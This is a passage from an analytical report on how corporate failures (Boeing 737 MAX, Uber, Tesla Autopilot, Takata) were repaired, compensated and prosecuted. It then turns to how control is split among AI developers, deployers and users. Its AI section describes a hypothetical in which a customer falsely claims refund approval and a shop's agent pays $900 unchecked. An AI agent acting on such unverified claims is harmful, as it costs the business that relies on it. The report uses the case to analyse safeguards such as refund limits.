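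In November 2021 Boeing accepted sole liability for the crash. It agreed that the pilots, the sensor's maker and the supplier of the flight-control software were not at fault, according to AviationPros' *Boeing accepts sole responsibility for 737 MAX crashes*. FlightGlobal quotes Boeing's commitment that it "does not blame nor allege that any other person or entity was responsible". Under the *Agreed Order on Joint Motion to Approve Stipulation* (2021), Boeing must pay all the compensatory damages that the victims' families can prove. In return it avoided punitive damages, which a court awards to punish a defendant.

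Boeing then settled most of the claims on confidential terms. Three families have taken their cases to a verdict in Chicago, and each jury decided only how much Boeing should pay.

| Victim | Verdict | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Shikha Garg, UN environmental consultant | November 2025 | $28.45 million |
| Samya Stumo | May 2026 | $49.5 million |
| Mick Ryan, engineer at the UN World Food Programme | August 2026 | $29 million |

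With interest, the Garg family was due about $35.8 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Crash Victim's Estate Awarded $28 Million by Chicago Jury* (2025). Yamat (2026) reported in *Jury awards $49.5 million to family of 24-year-old who died* that the Stumo award included $21 million for the victim's suffering on board, $12 million for her relatives' grief and $16.5 million for their loss of her company. The Ryan verdict came in one of the last remaining suits, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026).

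Because Boeing accepted liability, the families did not have to prove that the aircraft was defective, or wait while Boeing, its suppliers and the airline blamed one another. It also meant that the company that controlled the design had to pay all the compensation, which avoids the weakness in the four-company example. Even so, the first verdict came more than six years after the crash.

The drawback was that no jury examined how the crash came about, including why Boeing left MCAS out of the manual, who knew about the test pilot's ten-second response, and whether the suppliers should have noticed a problem. The House committee had already published much of this, but it had no power to assign liability. The Stumo family also sought punitive damages from Boeing's executives and suppliers. The court dismissed those claims, and the family's lawyers indicated they would appeal, according to Michigan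 Public's *Jury orders Boeing to pay $49.5 million to family* (2026).

A damages trial can still matter to a family for reasons other than money. Finn (2026), in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*, reported that Naoise Connolly Ryan, Mick Ryan's widow, heard Boeing admit full responsibility in a public courtroom for the first time. Her lawyer had said she wanted accountability from a jury and was unwilling to accept money directly from Boeing.

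None of this led to the aircraft's repair, because the FAA had approved the corrected MAX a year before Boeing accepted liability. Fear of lawsuits may have pushed Boeing to act earlier, but probably less than the grounding did. If the families of all 157 victims had won the average of the three verdicts, Boeing would have owed about $5.6 billion. Senate staff put the total cost of the crashes and the grounding at more than $20 billion. The comparison is rough, since the settlements are secret and the larger figure probably includes some of them.

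### The criminal case against Boeing

In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. The charge concerned Boeing's dealings with the FAA group that set pilot training, which had received incomplete and inaccurate information about MCAS. Prosecutors did not charge the company with causing deaths. The same day, they agreed to put off the prosecution for three years and then drop it if Boeing met the terms of the agreement.

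Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay $2.5 billion. About 70% of this was compensation to airlines for the grounding, and Boeing could count what it had already paid them toward that amount. The victims' families were to receive $500 million. The fine was $243.6 million, Boeing's own estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training. A fine equal to the gain is a weak deterrent, because a company that expects to escape detection some of the time would still expect to profit.

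The agreement required a programme to prevent and detect fraud, particularly in Boeing's dealings with regulators and airlines. Boeing had already made some changes more directly related to safety. It had set up a safety committee on its board, and its engineers now reported through the chief engineer instead of the business units. Prosecutors decided that Boeing did not need an independent monitor because, in their view, the misconduct was not widespread, senior management had not facilitated it, and other Boeing staff had told different FAA officials about the expansion of MCAS. Boeing would report on its own progress.

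John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, called Boeing's deferred prosecution agreement one of the worst he had seen, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Columbia Law Professor John Coffee Says Boeing Deferred Prosecution Agreement*. He objected that prosecutors could not know how far the misconduct had spread, since no independent law firm had investigated it.

The agreement's three-year term ended on 7 January 2024, two days after the door plug came off the Alaska Airlines flight. In May the department declared that Boeing had broken the agreement. It gave its reasons in an attachment to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025). Between 2021 and 2023, Boeing had identified in its own risk assessments that doing assembly work out of sequence could lead it to deliver an unairworthy aircraft, but executives had given moving aircraft through the factory priority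 over reducing such work. The company's compliance office, which was responsible for preventing fraud, took no part in the assessments. The 2025 agreement describes these findings as the prosecutors' own views, and Boeing did not have to endorse them.

The timing suggests that self-reporting was a poor check. The department had received Boeing's reports for three years but declared the breach only after an accident exposed the same kinds of problems in the factory.

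#### The failed plea and the 2025 agreement

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024) would have required the company to serve three years' probation and spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety. The government would have chosen an independent monitor, who would have filed a public summary of each annual report.

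Judge Reed O'Connor of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas rejected the plea that December. In his *Order* (2024), he objected to a clause under which the government would choose the monitor in keeping with its commitment to diversity, which he thought would bring race into the decision. He also objected that the deal sidelined the court, because the monitor would answer to the government and Boeing could ignore the monitor's advice on preventing fraud without breaking its probation. O'Connor wrote that after three years of government oversight, it was fair to say that the attempt to ensure compliance "has failed".

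After the rejection, the department made a deal that was no stronger. In May 2025 it agreed not to prosecute Boeing in return for commitments worth $1.1 billion.

| Agreement | Work required | Who would check it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred prosecution, January 2021 | A programme to prevent fraud | Boeing, reporting to prosecutors | Prosecutors declared a breach in May 2024 |
| Guilty plea, July 2024 | A stronger programme, tied to safety and quality, and $455 million of spending | A monitor chosen by the government | The judge rejected it in December 2024 |
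| Non-prosecution, May 2025 | A similar programme and the same $455 million | A consultant proposed by Boeing and approved by prosecutors | The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 |

Only $243.6 million of the $1.1 billion is a further fine. Another $444.5 million is for the victims' families, and Boeing must spend the remaining $455 million on its own programmes. Boeing can count spending since July 2024, ten months before it signed the agreement, towards this last amount.

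The consultant advises Boeing on preventing fraud and may not review the substance of its design, engineering or manufacturing decisions. Boeing can decline a recommendation if it gives the prosecutors its reasons. The reports stay confidential unless the department decides otherwise, so the public may never learn whether the work was done. The consultant's scope is limited for a sensible reason, to avoid having a second authority second-guess the FAA. But checking the safety of Boeing's aircraft therefore remained the FAA's job, as it would have been without a prosecution.

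O'Connor harshly criticized the 2025 deal but approved the dismissal. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), he agreed with the objecting families that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of ...". He called the department's fear of losing at trial "unserious" because the department held a signed confession. But under the precedents that bound him, a judge may not block a dismissal merely because he disagrees with the prosecutors about the public interest. He found that the prosecutors had not acted in bad faith and had consulted the families.

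The department counted the families of 110 victims as supporting the resolution or not opposing it, while nearly 100 families opposed it (Yamat and Stengle, 2025, *Boeing won't face a criminal conspiracy charge*). Some of the opponents appealed. In March, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors had respected the families' right to be consulted and that the court had no jurisdiction to review whether the dismissal was wise. It refused a rehearing on 22 May (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. The Boeing Company*).

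### Charging the person closest to the failure

Prosecutors charged only one individual over the MAX, Mark Forkner, who had been Boeing's chief technical pilot for the aircraft. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him of defrauding Boeing's airline customers. His main defence was that he was a scapegoat for a wider failure in the company's culture. The 2021 agreement had described a narrow deception by two technical pilots, which made the individuals' role seem larger and the company's smaller. By 2025 the department was citing his acquittal as a reason to doubt that it could convict Boeing. O'Connor pointed out that the scapegoat defence was consistent with the case against the company, which had admitted the facts.

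After an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian, prosecutors won a conviction against its safety driver but did not charge the company. The car struck Elaine Herzberg on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to take over if the software failed, but she had been looking at her phone.

The NTSB found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian, partly because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had turned off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. A few months before the crash, it had also cut the staff in each car from two to one. The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's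 weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing.

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez, the safety driver, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' probation. Her conviction may warn other safety drivers to pay attention, but people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and Uber had removed the colleague who might have noticed that she was distracted.

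The corrections came years before the plea. Arizona suspended Uber's testing within days of the death. When the company returned to public roads in Pittsburgh that December, it again put two people in each car and kept the Volvo's emergency braking on. Thompson saw a flaw in holding only companies responsible. The Uber case has the opposite flaw, since the criminal law dealt only with the person who had the least power over the design.

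### A jury divides the blame between Tesla and a driver

*Benavides v. Tesla* is a clearer example of comparative fault. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control.

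McGee had already settled with the victims when the case against Tesla came to trial in Miami. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, did too little to keep them attentive and oversold what the system could do. Tesla argued that McGee was solely to blame because he was speeding and looking for his phone. On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%.

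The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million. Florida uses several liability, so Tesla owed only its third, about $43 million, and the victims could not collect McGee's share from it. But the jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which courts do not divide by fault because they punish one defendant's conduct. Tesla's total of roughly $243 million was nearly twice the whole loss. Punitive damages can therefore restore an incentive to prevent harm that sharing liability weakens. Boeing's agreement with the families ruled them out.

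The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla argues on appeal that the driver caused the crash and that the trial contained serious legal errors. The verdict did not cause the Autopilot update of December 2023, which came 20 months earlier, although the pending lawsuits may have added to the pressure for it. The verdict's effect on later designs is still hard to judge. After losing, Tesla settled several other Autopilot cases on confidential terms, which suggests that the verdict made such cases more expensive for the company, but settling a case does not in itself change a car's software.

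### What studies of liability have found

Researchers can study how much the threat of lawsuits improves safety in general by looking at two changes in who could expect to be sued, one in small aircraft and one in medical implants. These changes are closer to an experiment than individual cases, which cannot show the general effect.

American production of small private aircraft fell from almost 18,000 in 1978 to under 1,000 a year in the early 1990s, and manufacturers blamed lawsuits over old aircraft. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which generally bars suits against the maker of a small aircraft once it is 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) compares accidents among aircraft over and under the age limit, before and after the law.

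Helland and Tabarrok found that the probability of an accident fell by roughly 14% after the makers of old aircraft were shielded from lawsuits. It should have risen if lawsuits had been keeping those aircraft safe. Evidence on how owners and pilots behaved also supported the researchers' conclusion that people take more care when they cannot expect a manufacturer to pay. Economists call it moral hazard when people take more risk because someone else will bear the cost.

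The result applies best where users control much of the risk, as private pilots do and passengers on a 737 MAX did not. The study also provides little evidence about the design of new products, because 18-year-old aircraft were built long before the law could affect their design, and makers of new aircraft still faced lawsuits. Liability for the user's mistakes and liability for the maker's design may have quite different effects, even when a single verdict covers both, as in *Benavides*.

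The study of implants covers lawsuits against suppliers. In the 1980s a small company, Vitek, sold jaw implants coated with a material made from Teflon, which broke down in patients' bodies. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, the large chemical company that had supplied the Teflon, though each implant contained only a few cents' worth. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars defending them, and in the early 1990s it and other suppliers restricted sales of materials for permanent implants.

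In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990. Implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others. Patents for the polymers used in implants did not fall significantly, presumably because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' market. The device makers that had depended on those materials therefore lost the most.

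Like the insolvent company in the $30 million example, the party most at fault here could not pay. Victims in such cases look for a supplier that can, and a supplier that earns little from a risky use may stop serving it. Congress responded in 1998 with a law that protects suppliers of implant materials from most such suits, unless they also made or sold the device or failed to meet its specifications. Galasso and Luo measured a fall in patents, which does not show that patients were worse off, because some of the implants that nobody developed might have failed as Vitek's did.

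## Comparing which mechanisms led to repair

In the 737 MAX case, prosecutors and courts mainly decided who paid, while a stop-use order governed the repair. The table compares this case with the others.

| Mechanism | Could apply the fix | Could compel it | Reach measured? | Fix at source | Fix in the field | Change of duty | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX grounding | Boeing and airlines | FAA | Yes, for each aircraft | Yes, in 20 months | Every US aircraft before it flew | Yes, the 2020 Act | Separate |
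| FDA-supervised recall (Philips) | Philips | FDA and a court | Only registered machines | Yes, but some repairs added faults | Five years; share of all machines unknown | For Philips only | $1.1 billion, separately |
| Takata repair schedule (US) | Carmakers and dealers | NHTSA, but not over drivers | Yes | Yes, but early parts were also faulty | More than four-fifths by 2024 | For this recall only | Separate trust fund |
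| Federal patch deadline | Agencies | CISA | Partly | Already available | 54% on time for severe flaws due in a week | Yes, a standing order | None |
| Voluntary patching | Each organisation | Usually nobody | Partly, by outside scans | Already available | 34% on time for the same flaws | None until the EU's new rules | Unknown |
| AWS's own repair | AWS | Nobody at the time | Not needed | Faulty automation off at once; the rest unknown | Same as fix at source | None imposed | Service credits |
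| CrowdStrike's own repair | CrowdStrike and customers | Nobody | By the company | First check in six days | Machines back in about ten days; reach of the check unknown | None imposed | Small settlements; Delta's suit is open |
| Damages (Ethiopian crash) | Boeing | Courts, for payment only | Not applicable | Came earlier | Came earlier | None | Verdicts and secret settlements |
| Prosecution of Boeing | Boeing | Prosecutors, by agreement | Mostly self-reported | Aircraft fixed earlier; fraud controls judged inadequate in 2024 | Not applicable | Temporary commitments | $944.5 million for families |

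Once a failure became public, the maker or operator nearly always issued some correction. The cases differ much more in how many copies were corrected and how long that took. Compensation followed a different pattern, as AWS repaired quickly and owed customers little, while Philips repaired slowly and paid a large settlement.

### Four conditions that might explain the differences

Repair may go better when the party ordered to fix a product controls the fix, when an authority can stop use until the fix is in place, when someone knows where every copy of the product is, and when an outsider checks the work. The next table leaves out damages and prosecution because neither included an order to repair a product.

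| Case | Ordered party controls the fix | Use can be stopped | Copies are known | Outsider checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX grounding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Philips recall | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Takata schedule | Partly | No, only warnings | Partly | Yes |
| Federal patch deadline | Yes, once an update exists | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Voluntary patching | No order | No | No | No |
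| AWS | No order | No | Yes | No |
| CrowdStrike | No order | No | Yes | No |

Only the MAX meets all four conditions, and it also has the most complete repair, so it is weak evidence about which condition mattered most.

The best evidence on control comes from the FAA's two orders about the MAX. The first gave crews instructions for responding to MCAS. The second grounded the aircraft, which put pressure on Boeing to change MCAS. Both orders concerned the same aircraft and fault, but the second was much harsher, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of control from the effect of a ban.

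The Takata recalls also provide evidence on stopping use. In 2018 carmakers were telling owners of some 2006 Ford Rangers not to drive them, and NHTSA reported that the share repaired rose from 6% in January to 82% in October. This was only a warning, and other outreach was under way, so the warning may not explain the whole increase. Some owners also ignore warnings or don't hear about them. In February 2026 FCA US, which makes Chrysler and Jeep vehicles, told owners not to drive about 225,000 cars that still needed the repair, according to CollisionWeek's *FCA Issues ‘Do Not Drive’ Warning for 225,000 Vehicles* (2026).

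Australia went further by making the Takata recall compulsory, and its states and territories imposed registration sanctions on unrepaired cars. The consumer regulator, the ACCC, announced a 99.9% completion rate in *Car manufacturers complete 99.9 per cent of Takata airbag recall*, but that figure includes 312,000 vehicles that never got a new airbag. Some were stolen, written off or long unregistered, while about 99,000 had owners whom carmakers could not reach or who did not reply. If the 312,000 are not counted as complete, the rate is about 90% of 3.06 million vehicles.

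That is still better than the US result. *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (Buretta, 2020) put US completion at 79% in December 2020 for the groups of vehicles that had been under recall longest. Registration sanctions may explain part of the gap, but Australia also required carmakers to account for every vehicle by the end of 2020.

NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) warns that such sanctions would fall hardest on people with few other ways to travel and on owners of older cars, who tend to have lower incomes. Stopping use of a Philips ventilator could itself be dangerous.

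Knowing where the copies are is only a limited help in getting them repaired. Cars are registered, yet on average only 65.8% of the vehicles in US recalls begun between 2012 and 2022 were repaired. NHTSA attributes this mainly to vehicle age, since about 87% of vehicles up to three years old get repaired. Registers also go out of date. Buretta found that once a recall passed 60% completion, the registration details for about half of the remaining vehicles were wrong. With the Log4j flaw, organisations cut the share of affected machines by about three-quarters in under a year, although nobody had a full list. A complete list may matter most for repairing the last copies.

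Outside checks have a mixed record too. Buretta, who monitored the Takata recalls, reported that their completion rates after 18 months were 120% to 200% higher than those of other recalls of similarly old vehicles. But he was judging a programme he had helped to run, and the Takata recalls had far more publicity. Supervision also did not keep carmakers on schedule. More than 7 million of the nearly 20 million inflators they had to repair by the end of 2017 remained unrepaired, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Regulators Slam Low Takata Air Bag Recall Rate by Carmakers* (2018). Still, *Takata Recall Update* reported that only 22.5% of the inflators then under recall had been repaired in October 2015, just before the schedule began.

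### Three awkward cases

AWS repaired its fault quickly although nobody ordered it to. It controlled the whole repair, and every minute of delay prolonged the loss of service, so an order would probably have made little difference to the first step. An order might have mattered more for the later steps, which guarded against a rare repeat and no longer affected daily service.

Philips was clearly responsible for its recall, but the recall still took more than five years, partly because the company lacked replacement machines at first and didn't have many patients' addresses throughout. Naming one responsible party settles who must do the repair, but it doesn't remove the other causes of delay. Many of the other device recalls that GAO audited were also slow.

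The grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX led to only a partial repair. It corrected MCAS, the fault it targeted, but did much less about the weaknesses in Boeing's factory and in the FAA's oversight. A little over three years after flights resumed, a door plug came off another MAX.

Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, studied every recall by makers of passenger cars sold in the United States from 1966 to 1999. They found that voluntary recalls did more than mandated ones to reduce later mandated recalls. They attribute this partly to companies learning less deeply when a recall is ordered from outside. A company under orders may correct the named defect and look no further. But carmakers that recalled cars voluntarily may also have been more careful to begin with, and Haunschild and Rhee did not measure how many cars got repaired.

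### Other explanations for the pattern

The number of deaths does not predict how quickly repairs came in these cases. AWS and CrowdStrike acted within days of failures that mainly cost customers money, while the Takata repairs dragged on despite 28 confirmed US deaths. Deaths may better explain when regulators issue strong orders. The FAA grounded the MAX only after a second crash. If deaths prompt regulators to issue orders that then lead to repair, crediting the orders alone overstates what a regulator could achieve after a less visible failure.

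Market concentration fits the pattern better. Boeing could correct the MAX and Amazon could correct the AWS service, whereas the Takata recalls needed 19 carmakers and Log4j needed thousands of organisations. The effect of concentration is hard to separate from that of control, because a sole supplier usually controls the fix and often knows where the copies of its product are. Having one supplier was also not enough in the Philips case.

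Some mechanisms, such as the MAX grounding, work through commercial loss. Loss is also partly a rival explanation for repair, because it can prompt companies to act without any regulator. Edwards found that organisations fixed listed software flaws about 2.5 times as fast, on average, if criminals were known to use them for ransomware. Those flaws may also have been easier to notice, but fear of an expensive attack is a plausible reason for the difference. Such fear would help explain why some organisations patch without a binding deadline.

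Publicity could lead to both an order and a repair. *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (2022) covered 22 carmakers in the United States from June 2009 to December 2020. More news about the safety of a company's cars led to more voluntary recalls, but only for severe defects, and did not lead to more involuntary recalls. Journalists may have been reporting on defects that were already heading for a recall. The study counts recalls that began, so it cannot show whether attention helps to finish them. Attention usually fades long before a recall ends.

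### Studies that compare remedies

The broadest comparison, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016), combined 80 results from 58 studies on deterring corporate crime. The studies covered laws, punishment, regulatory policy, and several remedies used together. Only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies on its own, and not in every type of study, while using several remedies together had a consistent effect. *In Search of Donald Campbell*, an essay on the findings, accepts them within the limits of the data and stresses the value of more inspections.

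This suggests that prosecution alone is a weak tool, which fits the Boeing case. But the studies measured offending, and a company can leave a fault in place without breaking a law. When remedies are combined, as in the MAX and Takata cases, we also can't tell which one worked. In *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (2018), Rorie, Alper and colleagues, including Schell-Busey, later used data from a meta-analysis of corporate crime to argue that pooling results is problematic when researchers define the subject differently.

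Narrower comparisons measure repair more directly. One compares federal agencies with other organisations on the patch deadline. Another comes from the Takata recalls, in which state motor vehicle departments put their logos on letters to owners. Buretta compared repairs in Arkansas and Ohio with those in states of similar climate that had not sent letters. Repairs rose to about three times the expected level in both states, although the gain was small compared with the number of cars still unrepaired. The letters did not require owners to act, but owners apparently trusted the state more than a carmaker, so some of what looks like resistance to repair may be distrust of the sender.

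None of these studies compares groundings, recalls, patch deadlines and lawsuits on the same measure of repair. Even for car recalls alone, NHTSA noted a lack of peer-reviewed research on which ways of communicating lead owners to act.

### What a larger sample would need

A few chosen cases can disprove a simple rule, but they cannot show how much each condition contributes to repair. The AWS case disproves the claim that nobody repairs without compulsion, and the Philips case disproves the claim that a clear owner guarantees speed. The second table has only seven rows, several of them marked "partly", while four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, or 256 with the four rival explanations added.

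A better study would start from a full list of known faults, including those nobody repaired, instead of famous failures. For each fault, researchers would record when the maker first knew, who received an order, and what share of copies had the fix after fixed periods such as one, two and five years. They would also record deaths, news coverage, losses and the number of suppliers. Coders should judge conditions such as whether control was clear without knowing how the repair turned out, since they may be more likely to call control "clear" in a case that went well.

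Regulators already hold some of this information. NHTSA processed 1,073 recalls in 2024. But carmakers report one completion rate for a whole recall, even when it covers several models and years, which hides the effect of age. The number of vehicles under recall can also change. Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026) reported that the two companies recalled about 1.6 million more vehicles over Takata inflators in November 2026. Regulators also use different terms. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) point out in *What Is and Isn't a Product Recall* that the FDA uses "recall", "correction" and "market withdrawal" for what seem to be similar actions, while Boeing and the FAA did not call the MAX's withdrawal from service a recall.

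A change in state law could provide a cleaner test sooner. On 1 December 2026 Eric Green, the trustee of the Takata compensation fund, asked officials in 56 US states and territories to make the repair a condition of renewing a car's registration, passing an inspection or transferring ownership. EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion* named none that had agreed. If only some states adopt the rule, researchers could compare repairs of the same models in both groups of states, before and after the change, with the same carmakers and the same defect.

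## Who controls what between model developers, deployers and users

Boeing controlled the software that had to change after the 737 MAX crashes, and Amazon controlled its failed database. In a service built on an AI model, different parties control different parts, and a bad result can come from any one part or from how the parts interact.

An online shop that sells household appliances might use an AI agent to answer customers' questions, look up orders and issue refunds. The shop is the deployer and the customer is the user. The shop pays a developer for a hosted model, which runs on servers the developer controls. When a customer types a message, the shop's software adds its own standing instructions, the customer's order records and a list of tools the agent may use, then sends all of this to the developer's servers. The model returns either a reply or a request to use a tool, such as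 the one that issues refunds. The shop's software then carries out the request or refuses it.

| Part of the service | Who can see a fault | Who can fix it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer, by testing; the shop sees only odd behaviour | The developer | The developer can withdraw the model; the shop can change to another |
| The developer's safeguards, such as filters for dangerous requests | The developer; the shop, if they block ordinary customers | The developer, though the shop can add its own filters | The developer |
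| Instructions to the model | The shop | The shop | The shop |
| Permission to use tools | The shop, from its payment records | The shop | The shop |
| Access to customers' data | The shop | The shop | The shop |
| Monitoring | The shop sees conversations and payments; the developer sees model traffic, as far as its privacy terms allow | Each for its own records | The developer can suspend the shop's account; the shop can switch off the agent |
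| Final use | The customer, if the error is noticeable | The shop, by correcting the answer or payment | The customer can leave; the shop can switch off the agent |

Suppose a customer tells a shop's AI agent that a manager has already approved a $900 refund, and the agent pays it without checking. The developer trained a model that acts on such claims, and the shop gave it a refund tool with no limit and did not instruct it to verify approvals. The developer would probably never notice the mistake, because the conversation looks like any other.

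The quickest fix is a limit in the shop's own software that sends any refund above $100 to an employee. It works even if people can still trick the model, much as the Therac-20's hardware circuits stopped the beam when its software failed. But the limit doesn't prevent wrong answers. If the agent tells a customer that it is safe to cover a heater, there is no payment to block, and the shop depends much more on the quality of the model.

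Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, give three reasons why an organisation may not know about a risk in the AI it uses. A supplier may withhold the information, probably for commercial reasons, a supplier may not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk may appear only when parts from different suppliers work together. They conclude that nobody in the supply chain has complete information. For example, when a shop uses a model, the developer knows the model's general weaknesses but not the shop's refund rules, while the shop knows its refund rules but not the model's weaknesses.

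The power to stop a harm is also more widely held than the power to correct it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) separates halting a harm from correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. The shop can halt the refunds in minutes by switching off one tool, but it cannot retrain the model. It could move to another developer's model, although Hopkins and colleagues point out that this can be costly for a company that has built its product around one model's quirks.

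### The same agent on an open-weight model

The division of control changes if the shop uses an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. If the shop runs the model on its own computers, the developer cannot see or filter the conversations, suspend the shop's access or replace a faulty version. A modest amount of further training can also remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The developer can publish a better version, but like Log4j's maintainers, it has no list of who is running the old one and cannot make them switch.

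With an open-weight model, the shop gains some of the power that the developer loses. It can retrain the model, and nobody can withdraw or alter the shop's copy without its agreement, as can happen with a hosted model. Few shops have staff who could use this power well, so many would pay a cloud company to run the model for them. That company could cut off the shop's access, but it could not disable copies running elsewhere.

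EU lawmakers have begun to match providers' duties to how much control they keep after release. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent if such images are the system's purpose, or if they are a foreseeable result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Its introductory text suggests that a provider with effective control, for example through a website, could be expected to track and report misuse. If someone gets around the safeguards, the provider's duties depend partly on how it released the system, including whether it was open source. It makes sense not to demand repairs that a company cannot make, but most of the protection then has to come from safeguards built in before release.

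### How contracts move the risk

Contracts between developers and deployers do not closely follow this division of control. The services agreement that OpenAI published in 2025 forbids business customers from using the service, or letting their own users do so, "in a way that violates applicable laws or OpenAI Policies". A shop that deploys an agent built on the service is therefore responsible to OpenAI for what its customers do with the agent, although it cannot control what they type.

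OpenAI also takes on some risk through an indemnity, a promise to cover legal claims against another party. Its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, protect business customers against "any third party claim that Customer's use or distribution of Output infringes" somebody's intellectual property. The indemnity does not apply if the customer or its users "knew or should have known" that the output was likely to infringe, or if they switched off or ignored relevant safeguards. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, counts six such conditions. A shopper whom the agent misled about a heater has no intellectual property claim, so this indemnity would not help the shop.

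Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover a business customer's "use of Anthropic API keys", the credentials that let a company's software reach the model. Like AWS's standard agreement, the terms exclude indirect losses and cap liability, in this case at what the customer paid Anthropic in the previous 12 months, according to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap*. Anthropic may also suspend access without being liable for the suspension, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*.

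If the shop paid $50,000 a year under terms like these and lost $2 million in improper refunds over a weekend, it could recover at most 2.5% of its loss. It would first have to show that the developer had broken the contract, which is hard when developers promise so little about what a model will do. OpenAI's terms for individuals also do not guarantee accuracy and leave people to rely on the output at their own risk, according to ConductAtlas' *Liability and Warranty Disclaimer for AI Outputs*. ConductAtlas found such clauses on 285 of the 352 platforms it tracks, so AI developers are following the normal practice of online services.

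A developer can reasonably defend the cap on its liability because it does not know how large the shop's refunds are or whether an employee checks them, so it could hardly set a price for unlimited liability. This argument is weaker when the fault lies in training, which only the developer can correct, but the cap still applies.

### The moral crumple zone

A contract divides losses between companies, but within a company, blame can fall on the employee closest to the failure. In 2019 Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, called this person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of a technology they had little control over.

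Elish's examples include Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. She argues that the crash was caused mainly by how the crew and the automation interacted, which no certificate covered. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification recognised, so the pilots seemed to be the only part of the system that had failed.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that organisations are repeating this pattern with AI. They describe a medical chatbot that recommends a medicine the patient should not take. The nurse must now check the chatbot's advice, and so gets the blame for missing the error. In their view, managers often add a "human in the loop" without asking whether the system suits the work. They also cite research from 1983 that explains why people make poor backups for automation. Someone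 who is not in active control becomes complacent and loses track of what is happening, as the safety driver in Uber's test car did.

The paper draws its lessons from well-known disasters and does not count how often operators take the blame, so it cannot show how common this is in AI. Sometimes the deployer is held responsible instead. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements and held the airline responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the case in discussing deployers' responsibility.

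Still, their warning applies to the shop's refund limit. An employee who has to review 400 refund requests in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each. After a few weeks in which nearly all of them are genuine, the employee will probably approve most on sight. Without enough time, the order records and the authority to say no, the employee can't protect the shop and is mainly there to take the blame.

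### When the deployer is best placed to prevent harm

Responsibility need not always shift to the developer, since the deployer chooses the task, the tools and the customers. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that one model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and help to screen job applicants, and that each use brings different risks. Rules that cover only the model may miss where the harm arises, so the paper recommends regulating uses and the whole chain of events that leads to harm.

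*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic let its model Claude run a small vending machine shop in its offices. The first version lost money. An improved version did much better there, but at the offices of the Wall Street Journal the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Anthropic's own offices had not been a good test of what other people would do with it. But a willingness to give things away is also a weakness in the model, and a new deployer might not expect it.

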